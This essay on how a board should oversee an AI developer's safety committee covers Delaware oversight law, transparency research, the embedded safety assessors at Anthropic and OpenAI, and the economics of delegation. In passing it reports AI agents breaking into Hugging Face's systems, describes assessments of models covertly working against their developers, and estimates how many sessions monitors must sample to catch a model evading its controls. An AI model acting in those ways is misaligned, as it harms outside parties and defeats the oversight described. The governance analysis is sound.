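Delaware law requires much less than this system. Under *In re Caremark* (1996), directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has an information and reporting system that they consider adequate. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients, and stockholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. Chancellor William Allen described the duty in his opinion approving a modest settlement.

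Caremark's board did not know about the violations, but it had a system that included internal audits and a written policy on payments to doctors. Allen thought the stockholders would probably have lost, and he called their claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors can be liable if they never set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it.

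The claim seemed almost hopeless until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received several warnings about contamination, but there was no sign in the minutes that the directors heard about them. The company argued that it had followed food-safety regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court replied that this didn't show any effort by the board itself to oversee a risk the court called "mission critical", and let the case proceed.

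*In re Boeing* (2021) applied the same reasoning to two crashes of the 737 MAX, which killed 346 people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss it regularly, and had no channel for employees' safety complaints to reach the directors. Managers mentioned safety when they chose to, mostly in connection with production schedules and publicity. The directors had also treated the first crash largely as a public-relations problem, so the Court of Chancery found enough in the complaint to support both kinds of claim.

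Both rulings came at an early stage, when the court has to assume that the stockholders' factual claims are true, so neither court decided whether the directors had broken their duty. The courts also didn't fault the directors for failing to test ice cream or check the design of a flight-control system. Courts ask whether directors made a genuine effort to hear about a central danger, and whether they ignored what they heard. They leave the design of the reporting system to the board. A director who spot-checks twenty files is doing more than courts require, and one who insists on approving each test gains little extra legal protection.

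A court could well treat model safety as central to an AI developer, as food safety was to Blue Bell. But these claims are strongest when the company has broken a law. In the *Citigroup* case (2009), the Court of Chancery refused to hold directors liable for failing to foresee losses on mortgage securities, which it saw as ordinary business risk. Stockholders of an AI developer would find it harder to win a case over a dangerous release that broke no safety rule.

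A board that sets up a safety committee avoids the most obvious failure at Blue Bell and Boeing, but its directors can no longer claim that they received no warnings. If the committee's quarterly page has shown the same overdue fix four times and the minutes record no question about it, the page helps stockholders who sue the directors.

### Openness and candour

Stockholders in *Marchand* built much of their case on board minutes, which Delaware law lets stockholders demand under certain conditions. Directors and committee members therefore know that outsiders may read their minutes, and this can change what they say.

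The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, provided an unusually clean test of how publishing transcripts affects what members say. Staff had recorded its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and most members believed that the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, its chairman, Alan Greenspan, acknowledged that typed transcripts still existed. The committee soon agreed to publish past and future transcripts after a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought their words would stay private with what they said after that decision.

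In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Hansen, McMahon and Prat studied how publication affected the committee's discussions, using software to sort members' statements into topics. Other things also changed around 1993, so they compared newer members with veterans, since newer members have more of a reputation to build and should respond more to publication.

Publication led the newer members to cover more topics and refer to more data when the committee discussed the state of the economy, which suggests better preparation. It also led them to take less part in the back-and-forth about what to do with interest rates. To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how often the topics a member raised came up later in what other members said. The newer members' influence rose by this measure, so the gain from preparation seems to have outweighed the loss from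 caution.

That conclusion depends on a measure of words, and members can take up a topic without making a better decision. Meade and Stasavage studied the same change in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) and found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals. The two findings are compatible, because members prepared more for the part of the meeting where they could look competent and kept quieter when they risked looking difficult.

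A safety committee needs private discussion more than most committees do. One member's half-formed worry about a test result may be the only warning the committee gets, and such a worry reads badly in a published transcript. Full publication could also push the real discussion into phone calls before the meeting, as Swank and colleagues argue. But a committee that discloses nothing can hide its members' poor preparation as easily as their honest doubts.

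A board can get most of the benefits of both written records and private discussion. The directors should receive the full test results and the members' written votes and reasons, but the discussion can stay unrecorded apart from ordinary minutes. Members then have to prepare, because their reasons will be on file, but they can still think aloud. Any public version can leave out details that would help an attacker.

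### Outside assessors inside AI developers

Since autumn 2026, some AI developers have given outside assessors desks in their offices. The assessors can inspect a developer's work continuously, and staff could also bring them complaints.

Some outside testers used to get less than a week with an AI model before its release, and others got no access until afterwards. By early 2026, several companies had given METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, access to their most capable internal models and other unpublished information. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which non-public information could go into the public version, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains.

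The pressure for more access came from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo Research argued that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators "employee-like access".

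In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, and that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or its practices but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute a redaction publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

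These terms are the most generous of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge.

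Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. The comparison slightly overstates the researchers' independence, because a regulator picks the examiners and the bank can't remove them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, argued that six people can't audit a leading AI developer and will spend most of their time just keeping up with its records.

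The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports Krell's point. Three outside researchers had six days on site at OpenAI, Mother Jones reported, and had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that these agents had significantly worse judgment than human researchers.

Sampling reduces how much assessors have to read, but it helps less when the fault is rare. If a model tries to get around its controls in one internal session out of 10,000, assessors need about 30,000 randomly drawn sessions for a 95 percent chance of including at least one such attempt. They also need to draw the sessions themselves, because reading more of them doesn't help if the selection leaves out the bad ones.

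OpenAI first published its own principles for assessors. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that they included time for the company to fix problems before publication. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the programme also supports its commitments under the White House accord.

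| Assessor | Task | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice (six people, four months) | Selected models at several stages of training, training records, monitoring systems, and staff whom OpenAI authorises | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
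| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Versions of the model from that run, with records of its training, tests and monitoring | Its findings |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour (six weeks) | A handful of models, including at least one unreleased, plus selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | A report on released models only, from which OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information |
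| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training and help to correct them | What Goodfire calls "deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons and findings as the work goes on |

METR can set its own priorities within the reinforcement learning run it is studying, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed, as the blog thezvi points out. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on agreement about its scope.

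Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has the most detailed rules on evidence. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or poses a security risk, or to protect intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so publicly. Apollo's announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential.

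### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

Many AI safety researchers said that OpenAI had fallen well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. None could read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message each other. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

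That rule does more damage than the missing Slack access because it makes a confidential approach impossible, and a frightened employee is the kind of person who might know about something missing from the records. OpenAI's assessors can look for problems themselves, but employees can hardly use them to raise concerns. Anthropic at least encourages its staff to approach METR, though some may still worry about who is watching.

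The critics also dislike the choice of subjects, and thezvi notes that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The blog also quotes three safety researchers, recently dismissed by OpenAI, who see the programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and in many cases approves the members of their teams. Mother Jones's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to check its account against others, but Transluce's announcement confirms that OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff.

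OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and seek official confirmation of what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive models and tools.

Some of the restrictions have a reasonable purpose. Details of a model's training are valuable to rivals, and a description of a weakness can help attackers until OpenAI fixes it. Requiring confirmation of employees' remarks prevents a misheard comment from becoming a published finding, and may make some employees speak more freely. But these are stronger reasons to limit what assessors publish than what they see, because OpenAI already screens assessors for security and makes them work on its own equipment.

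The disagreement became public in early December. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access the company planned to give at the start. Chen said the assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo could request more.

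Nightingale's researchers expect that Apollo will have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. But neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), so outsiders can't yet tell who is right. It would help in such cases to have the information Transluce has promised to publish: what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

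### Who hears the findings

A redacted public report is a poor way to inform a board, because the redacted passages may contain the evidence that the directors most need. Directors already have a duty of confidentiality, so trade secrets are no reason to withhold it from them.

Under the terms described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, including results on unreleased models, which Transluce may not publish. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly if that isn't enough. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Its work may well make the models safer, but a board should count it as help for management rather than as a check on management.

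Even unredacted findings can be filtered before they reach a committee. OpenAI decides which models and tests Transluce sees and whether to grant further requests. If managers leave out the worst test, the committee will receive a full report on only the other tests. The committee should therefore ask for the list of refused requests along with the findings, and should have the power to order access itself.

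Money is a smaller problem here than in Gujarat, at least for Transluce, which takes nothing from OpenAI except computing costs, equipment and a workspace. But an unpaid assessor can still depend on the company for the access it needs. OpenAI and Transluce plan to carry out a larger assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. An assessor that hopes for better access next year has some reason to be lenient. The Gujarat remedy would be for someone other than the developer to assign the assessors and decide how long they stay.

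When assessors report only to a board's safety committee, they help it check the managers, but the other directors don't learn whether the committee acted on the findings. A board that wants to oversee the committee needs the assessors to report to someone outside it as well. The invented company's board could require the assessors to send their full report to the committee and to the board's secretary on the same day. Three months later, the four directors outside the committee would meet the assessors, without managers or committee members present, and ask which findings had led to a change.

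## When oversight turns into micromanagement

A board that reads sampled files and meets outside assessors will sometimes know enough to disagree with its committee about a case. Under the test for micromanagement, the directors may question the committee as closely as they like but should let its decision stand. They will find this hard when they are fairly sure the committee is wrong. Overruling it may improve that one decision, but it also affects how hard the members work on the next one.

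### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to make a decision, from *real authority*, effective control over it. Suppose engineers could add any of a dozen packages of safeguards to a new model, and a few would ruin the model or leave a dangerous gap. The committee has studied the packages and recommends one. The board has the right to choose another, but it doesn't know which packages are bad, so it does best to approve the recommendation. The committee then has real authority over the choice, even though the board has formal authority.

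The board can take back real authority by studying the packages itself. But whenever it finds the package it likes best, it will choose that one regardless of the committee's research, so the committee has less reason to do research when the board does more of its own.

A simplified version of the model shows how much this can matter. Let E be the board's effort and e the committee's, each measured as the probability of finding out how good the packages are. The committee's research counts only if the board has found nothing, which has probability 1 − E. If each extra bit of effort costs the committee more in proportion to the effort it is already making, its best effort is a fixed multiple of 1 − E. With a multiple of 0.8, this gives

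e = 0.8 × (1 − E)

and the chance that at least one of the two is informed is

1 − (1 − E)(1 − e)

| Board's effort | Committee's effort | Chance that somebody is informed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 70% |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 83% |

If the committee kept working as before, a board effort of 0.5 would raise the chance from 80 to 90 percent. But the committee halves its own effort, so the chance falls to 70 percent. The chance is lowest, at 69 percent, when the board's effort is about 0.38, so half-hearted interference is the worst choice here. The board raises the chance above 80 percent only when its effort exceeds 0.75, and by then the directors are doing most of the job they created the committee to do.

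This can happen even if the members don't resent the board. Even if they would be perfectly happy with the board's favourite package, they don't need to search for themselves whenever the board finds it.

However, the result depends on how closely the board and the committee agree, because an informed committee recommends its own favourite, which may not be the board's. Suppose the board's favourite is worth 100 to the board and the committee's is worth 50. Before counting the directors' time, the board gets 40 on average when it makes no effort, 60 when its effort is 0.5, and 82 when its effort is 0.8. An effort of 0.5 does worse than no effort only if the committee's favourite is worth more than five sixths as much to the board as the board's own. The warning against half-hearted interference therefore applies to boards that have chosen their committee members well. A board with a badly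 chosen committee has a good reason to interfere, though it would do better to change the members.

### Questions that leave the decision alone

The committee's effort falls mainly because the board may overrule it. Suppose the board still investigates with an effort of 0.5, but the committee has the final say and uses the board's findings only when it has none of its own. Suppose also that the board's favourite package is worth half as much to the committee as the committee's own favourite. The committee's best effort is then 0.6 instead of 0.4, and the chance that at least one of them is informed rises back to 80 percent.

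The board's right to overrule also affects what the committee tells it. In the model, a committee that wants very different things from the board withholds facts that would speed up the board's own research, because a well-informed board is more likely to overrule it. A committee with the final say has no such reason to withhold them. Aghion and Tirole doubt that this result would hold in every more complicated version of the model. If the two sides' aims are close and communicating takes effort, the committee may even tell the board more when the board keeps the final say.

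A board that delegates work to a committee may struggle to convince it that the board will keep its word. Aghion and Tirole note that a boss can't solve this by promising not to supervise, because nobody would believe the promise. A boss who has too many people to supervise is more convincing. They conclude that an organisation does best when its supervisors are somewhat overloaded, since subordinates then know that their own work will usually decide the matter.

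A boss can also build a reputation for overruling people only on important matters, but this takes patience and many decisions. A board with one committee and eight releases a year may need a decade to build the reputation a factory manager builds in months, so it needs a written rule more. Making overrides harder also helps. In the specimen mandate, the board can end a long hold only by voting at two meetings. Directors will go to that trouble for a serious mistake but probably not for a matter of taste, and the committee can plan its work accordingly.

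Some kinds of checking don't discourage effort. Aghion and Tirole contrast their theory with the monitoring of known wrongs, such as embezzlement and tax evasion. Everybody knows in advance what counts as embezzlement, so more checking makes people behave better. A board can therefore check as strictly as it likes that each model had its 30 days of testing and its outside test. It should be more careful about checking when the committee is looking for dangers that nobody has described yet, because that work depends on the members' own initiative.

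Under the model, the board also has a reason to keep decisions it understands well from experience, because the committee's initiative adds little to them. A board of former software executives may know as much as any committee about when to tell customers of a security flaw, but much less about whether an AI model is hiding what it can do.

### Limits that make a committee work harder

Control can also increase effort. *Delegation with Endogenous States* (Gerardi, Maestri and Monzon, 2024) models a principal who limits an agent's choices to make the agent work. In the model, the two agree on the best decision once the facts are known, but the agent's effort changes the facts, and only the agent bears the burden of that effort.

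One of their examples is a manager who opens a new branch. Hard work attracts customers, and the manager then decides how many staff to hire. If the manager can choose any number, staffing will always match the number of customers, so a lazy manager never has an embarrassing mismatch to explain. But if the chief executive sets a minimum size, a manager who finds few customers ends up with a large, empty branch.

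For example, suppose that without effort by the manager, the right size for the branch is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 staff. Effort raises both ends of that range by the same amount, e, measured as a fraction of 100. The manager's loss from effort is e²/8, and the loss from any mismatch between the branch's actual size and its right size is the square of the mismatch, on the same scale. With no minimum size, the manager makes no effort. With a minimum of 50, a little more effort reduces the expected mismatch loss at the rate (0.5 − e)² and increases the effort loss at the rate e/4. These rates are equal at e = 0.25, so the range becomes 25 to 125. The branch is then too large one time in four, and never by more than 25 people.

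A minimum works here because effort raises the right answer, whereas a cap works when effort lowers it. If effort makes extreme results less likely, the principal should forbid both ends of the range. If effort makes them more likely, as when an official tries a new kind of project instead of copying an old one, the principal should forbid the middle. But Gerardi and colleagues also find cases in which a principal who wants more effort should allow more discretion rather than set tighter limits.

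A safety committee spends most of its effort learning the facts, so a model that Dezső Szalay published in 2005 fits it more closely. As Gerardi and colleagues summarise his result, the principal should ban the middling decisions that an agent would choose without doing any research. Suppose the right length of testing is anywhere from 0 to 100 days and the committee has no bias. A committee that hasn't read the file picks 50 days, with an average loss of 0.083. If the board bans everything between 30 and 70 days, that committee has to pick 30 or 70, and its average loss rises to 0.123. A well-informed committee sometimes wants a banned number too, but its average loss is only 0.005. The ban therefore raises the benefit of reading the file by about 40 percent, from 0.083 to 0.118. In Holmström's model, by contrast, the committee is already informed, so banning the middle of the range does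 only harm when all answers are equally likely.

A board could use this idea by requiring the committee either to clear a model or to hold it for at least 60 more days. Members who hadn't done the reading could no longer order two more weeks of tests and feel they had been careful. But such limits work by leaving a committee that hasn't done its work with a bad decision. For the branch manager, that means some wasted salaries. For a safety committee, it could mean releasing a model that needed three more weeks, which could harm people outside the company. The burden of proof in the specimen mandate prevents this by requiring a hold when the evidence is inconclusive. But it also weakens the incentive to do the reading, because members who don't mind delays can order a long hold without it.

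Whether a control raises or lowers effort depends mostly on how it affects the value of the committee's knowledge. A limit fixed in advance can make it worse for members to be uninformed while still letting their findings settle the case. A board that reopens individual decisions makes those findings matter less. Before adding a control, directors can ask whether a member who spends three days on a file could still change the outcome. The member could if the control is a compulsory outside test, but often couldn't if the full board votes again on every file.

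### How people react to control in the laboratory

These models assume that people care only about results and effort, but people may also dislike being controlled. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), an experiment with students in Zurich. Each agent had 120 points and could give some to a principal, who received two points for every point given. Before the agent chose, the principal could set a minimum or leave the agent free to give any amount.

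Imposing a minimum often left the principal worse off. It would always benefit the principal if agents were purely selfish, because they would give nothing if left free and exactly the minimum if not. When the available minimum was 5 points, agents gave about 25 on average if the principal left them free and about 12 if the principal imposed it. When it was 10 points, they gave 23 if left free and 17.5 if not. At 20 points the difference nearly disappeared, because the minimum made up for most of the lost goodwill. Weak control was therefore the most damaging kind, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, though for a different reason. Most principals seem to have expected this, since fewer than a third imposed the minimum when it was 5 or 10 points.

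Falk and Kosfeld also ran a version in which the experimenters set the minimum of 10 themselves. Agents gave more in this version than when the principal chose to impose the same minimum. They apparently disliked the principal's distrust more than the limit. This gives a board a reason to write strict rules before it appoints committee members, when nobody can take the rules personally.

Later experiments found a weaker effect. *Hidden costs of control* (2012), by Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner, reported four repeats of the versions with minimums of 5 and 10, with 476 participants. Some agents again gave less when controlled, but the loss was usually too small to cancel the benefit of the minimum. Yet when asked about imagined workplaces, the participants disliked control about as much as those in the original study. What people say about control may therefore be a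 poor guide to how they will act under it, so a board shouldn't give up a useful rule just because committee members say it would demotivate them.

Interference may also depend partly on the people who interfere. *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) describes a game, played for money, that models the conflict between control and initiative. A principal could keep the right to choose a project or give it to a subordinate. Both then decided how much to spend on finding out which projects were good.

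In a game run by Fehr and colleagues, principals gave away the right to decide less than half the time in the versions where delegating would have earned them more. People in control also put in more effort than was profitable, while many subordinates put in too little, which cost them money. Fehr and colleagues conclude that people value authority beyond what it earns them. Regret could explain part of the pattern, since a subordinate may hate seeing good work overruled, and a principal may hate losing money through somebody else's choice.

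Randomisation makes it easier to identify causes in laboratory games like these, but students playing for small sums are in a very different position from directors deciding about a model. The results still give directors reason to distrust the feeling that a matter is too important to delegate. They would do better to apply the cost-benefit rule for reserved matters.

### Purchasing officers, civil servants and aid workers

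The best field evidence comes from Punjab, Pakistan, where Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat ran a randomised experiment with 600 procurement officers for *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021). These officers buy everyday goods, such as paper and pens, for government offices. Normally, a government accounting office has to approve their purchases, and it can ask for more documents or delay the paperwork.

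The researchers gave some officers more authority by providing cash they could spend without prior approval and limiting the accountants to a fixed list of documents they could demand. Other officers could earn a bonus for getting good value, some got both the extra authority and the chance of a bonus, and the rest carried on as before.

Giving officers more authority, without bonuses, cut the prices they paid by 9 percent with no loss of quality. Bonuses alone did little on average. Authority had a larger effect where the accountants tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses worked only where the accountants did not cause delays, presumably because an officer waiting for a signature can't do much to earn a bonus. So the harm came mainly from some overseers who used their power badly. A board that suspects it is micromanaging should first measure how long its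 own reviews take. It could also copy the fixed list of documents, which lets an overseer keep checking without adding new demands halfway through.

Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger studied about 4,700 public projects in Nigeria for *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (2018). They used engineers' independent assessments of how complete each project was, and surveyed officials in the 63 organisations responsible. Completion rates were 18 percent higher where officials had one standard deviation more autonomy, and 14 percent lower where incentives and monitoring were one standard deviation stronger.

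The figures fit the view that close monitoring does harm, but they can't show how much of the difference it caused, because these management practices weren't assigned at random. Managers may watch staff more closely because projects are already going badly, or give more freedom to staff who are already good.

Dan Honig's *Navigation by Judgment* (2018) is more useful for deciding where control is likely to fail. Honig compared more than 14,000 projects from nine aid agencies and added eight case studies from Liberia and South Africa. Agencies that left more to the judgment of their field staff did better in unpredictable countries and on tasks whose results are hard to measure. Tight control from headquarters did less harm on tasks such as building roads, where headquarters can count the kilometres built. This study was not randomised either, so agencies that trust their staff may also differ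 in other ways. The success ratings also came from the agencies' own evaluations.

Honig's reasoning implies that a safety committee should have a lot of freedom, because new models are unpredictable and safety is hard to measure. But that difficulty in measuring safety also makes it hard to notice when a trusted committee has stopped doing its job. This is less of a problem for an aid agency, which eventually finds out whether a clinic is open.

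### Why these results may not carry over to catastrophes

A procurement officer who pays too much for paper wastes a little money, but the price shows up in the accounts and the officer can do better on the next purchase. A safety committee's worst mistakes may happen once in decades, be impossible to undo, and do much of their harm to people outside the company. An average over the committee's ordinary decisions can leave out nearly all of that risk.

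Suppose a board loosens its oversight and saves $1 million per release through faster decisions. The change also raises the chance of a $2 billion accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 per release. The extra expected loss is $1.8 million per release, so the change is a mistake. But a company with eight releases a year still has a 92 percent chance of getting through the next ten years without an accident. If it did, it would save $8 million a year, and a study like the one in Punjab would count the change as a success.

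High stakes alone don't justify micromanagement. If the committee's main job is to find dangers that nobody has listed, a loss of effort is especially harmful, and it won't show in the accounts. In the simplified model, a second check raises the chance of finding the answer to 90 percent if the committee keeps up its effort, but lowers it to 70 percent if the committee relaxes. No field study has measured which of these happens in a body that decides about catastrophic risks.

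Given this uncertainty, a board should prefer extra checks that the committee can't rely on. Members who know that the board will reread every file before a release can leave the hard reading to the directors. If the board instead draws a few files at random after the decisions are final, it may still find out careless members, but they can't count on it to correct their mistakes before the release. For the most dangerous releases, the board may want a second check beforehand anyway. If so, it should give that check to an outside team and have the committee record its own conclusion before seeing the team's results. Members could still count on the team to catch what they miss, but the record would show how often that happened.

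### Signs of too much control and too little

A board can look for changes in how its committee behaves, since it can't observe the committee's effort directly. Each of the signs below can have a harmless explanation, so the board should check the cause before it changes anything.

| Sign | Likely problem | What to check first | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee sends up decisions that the mandate gives to it | Too much control: members expect the board to second-guess them | Whether the clause is unclear | Send the decision back undecided, and rewrite the clause if necessary |
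| Reports grow longer | Too much control: members are protecting themselves from criticism | Whether the models have become more complicated | Restore the page limit, and move questions about details to the yearly sample |
| Members resign early | Too much control: their work no longer affects decisions | What they tell a director outside the committee in private | Stop reopening cases, or admit that the committee only advises |
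| Decisions take longer although testing doesn't | Too much control: members are waiting for informal approval | How many days pass between the last test result and the vote | Set a deadline for directors' comments, after which the committee goes ahead |
| The committee never refuses or delays anything | Too little control: members may not be looking for problems | Whether engineers fixed problems before the vote | Put the burden of proof on those who want the release, or change the members |
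| Directors learn of problems from customers, journalists or regulators | Too little control: bad news isn't reaching the board | Whether the committee knew | Add a trigger if it didn't know, and deal with the members if it did |

The board should respond as soon as the committee starts sending up decisions it could make itself, even if the directors are flattered to be asked. Suppose the committee sends up a model with a hacking score just below the trigger. If the directors try to help by deciding the case, the members will learn to send up the next one too. The board should explain the mandate's rule on such scores and return the file the same day.

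When decisions slow down, the board needs to know how long testing takes and how long the committee then takes to vote. If the average time between the last test result and the vote has risen from four days to fifteen, more careful testing can't explain that increase. Members may be phoning directors to find out how they would react. If the tests themselves are taking longer, the committee may simply be doing its job on more difficult models.

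A committee that never refuses anything is hard to judge when there are only a few releases. A good committee may refuse nothing because the engineers know its standards and fix problems in advance. The board can ask for three examples of changes that engineers made last year because they expected the committee to object. If nobody can name one, the directors should read the full file on the riskiest release and look for questions that committee members kept pressing after a weak answer.

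The number of times the board overrides the committee is also a misleading measure of interference. Aghion and Tirole point out that people don't make proposals they expect to be refused, so a boss who is never seen to overrule anyone may have complete control. In the invented company, the chair of the board might tell the committee over lunch that another delay would be "difficult". The committee then clears the model, and the minutes show no interference. To catch this, the secretary could log every contact between a director and a committee member about an open case, and the board could read the log once a year.

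Late papers can be a sign of the opposite problem, too little oversight. Aghion and Tirole show that a boss with little time tends to approve what is proposed. They suggest that a subordinate may therefore have a reason to submit a proposal late if the boss would dislike it. If the committee's papers on a reserved matter, such as publishing a model's weights, keep arriving the evening before the vote, the directors should postpone it. They could also set a rule that papers received less than five working days before a meeting go to the following one.

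A board can control its committee too much on some subjects and too little on others. Directors find it easier to discuss the wording of a press statement than a test of hacking skills, so they may rewrite every statement and never ask for the worst test result. The board could record how many minutes it spends on each subject over two meetings. If press statements took fifty minutes and test results ten, it could hand the statements to the chief executive and use the time to question the committee about its hardest case.

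## Correcting, overruling and replacing a committee

When a board finds that its committee has made a mistake, it can do anything from asking for an explanation to dissolving the committee. A strong response doesn't necessarily fix the problem better than a mild one, and it weakens the committee's independence more, because members who expect the board to overrule or dismiss them start voting the way they think the board wants.

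### Six responses, from mildest to strongest

The last column of the table lists procedures that make each response too much trouble to use over a minor disagreement. In the invented company, the four directors who don't sit on the safety committee would carry out these procedures.

| Response | When it fits | Cost to the committee's independence | What keeps it from becoming routine |
|---|---|---|---|
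| Ask for reasons | The directors don't understand a decision | Almost none, unless the questions hint at the answer they want | Questions go through the secretary in writing, and the decision stands meanwhile |
| Send the decision back with questions | The committee missed a fact or left an objection unanswered | Small, because members can reach the same result again | One return per decision, with a ten-day deadline |
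| Change the mandate for the future | The committee read the mandate sensibly, but the directors dislike where it led | Moderate if changes are frequent, because members can't rely on the rules | Notice to the committee, time for it to comment, and a six-month wait for any loosening |
| Override with published reasons | The decision is clearly wrong, and leaving it in place would do serious harm | High, because members learn that their work may not settle the matter | Three votes out of four, and reasons signed by those who voted for it |
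| Replace members | Members neglected the work, hid facts or kept repeating an error | High, because the remaining members may become afraid to dissent | Listed causes, an outside lawyer's findings, and a hearing for the member |
| Dissolve the committee | The board no longer needs it, or new members and a new mandate couldn't repair it | Total | Votes at two meetings, and a named body that takes over its powers the same day |

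The directors don't have to work through these steps in order. They should immediately remove a member who secretly took money from a supplier. If a model on the market is helping with break-ins, someone has to suspend it before anybody asks for reasons.

Sending a decision back can often achieve what an override would, with fewer drawbacks. American courts do something similar when they return a poorly reasoned decision to an agency, which may then reach the same result with better reasons. Suppose the committee clears a model without answering an engineer who asked whether its safety filter works in other languages. The board returns the file with that question, and the release waits until the committee answers it. A board that returns the same file three times is overruling the committee without admitting it, which is why the table allows only one return.

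Under the specimen mandate, overriding a committee's hold on a model is slow, but the board doesn't need an override to stop a model the committee has cleared, because clearance only permits a release. If the directors keep a cleared model off the market because they fear hacking, they are still second-guessing the committee and owe it their reasons. An override should cover only one model and, like the Treasury's reserve power over the Bank of England, expire after a set time.

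In Delaware, the board can take a director off a committee, but normally only the stockholders can remove her from the board itself. She will therefore still be present when the directors discuss her successor's work. That may be uncomfortable, but it also makes it harder for the board to get rid of a critic quietly.

### Judging the reasoning or the result

A board can judge its committee by process (how the members reached a decision) or by outcome (what happened afterwards). But knowing the outcome changes what people think of the process.

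*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind medical decisions, from −3 for "incorrect and inexcusable" to 3 for clearly correct. In one case, a doctor chose to perform a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but had an 8 percent chance of killing him. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The students knew the odds in both versions, so the death gave them no new information about the quality of the decision.

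The sample was only twenty students, but the result has held up. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending, and found a larger effect. The effect appeared even among participants who said that outcomes shouldn't count, so directors can't avoid the bias just by resolving to be fair.

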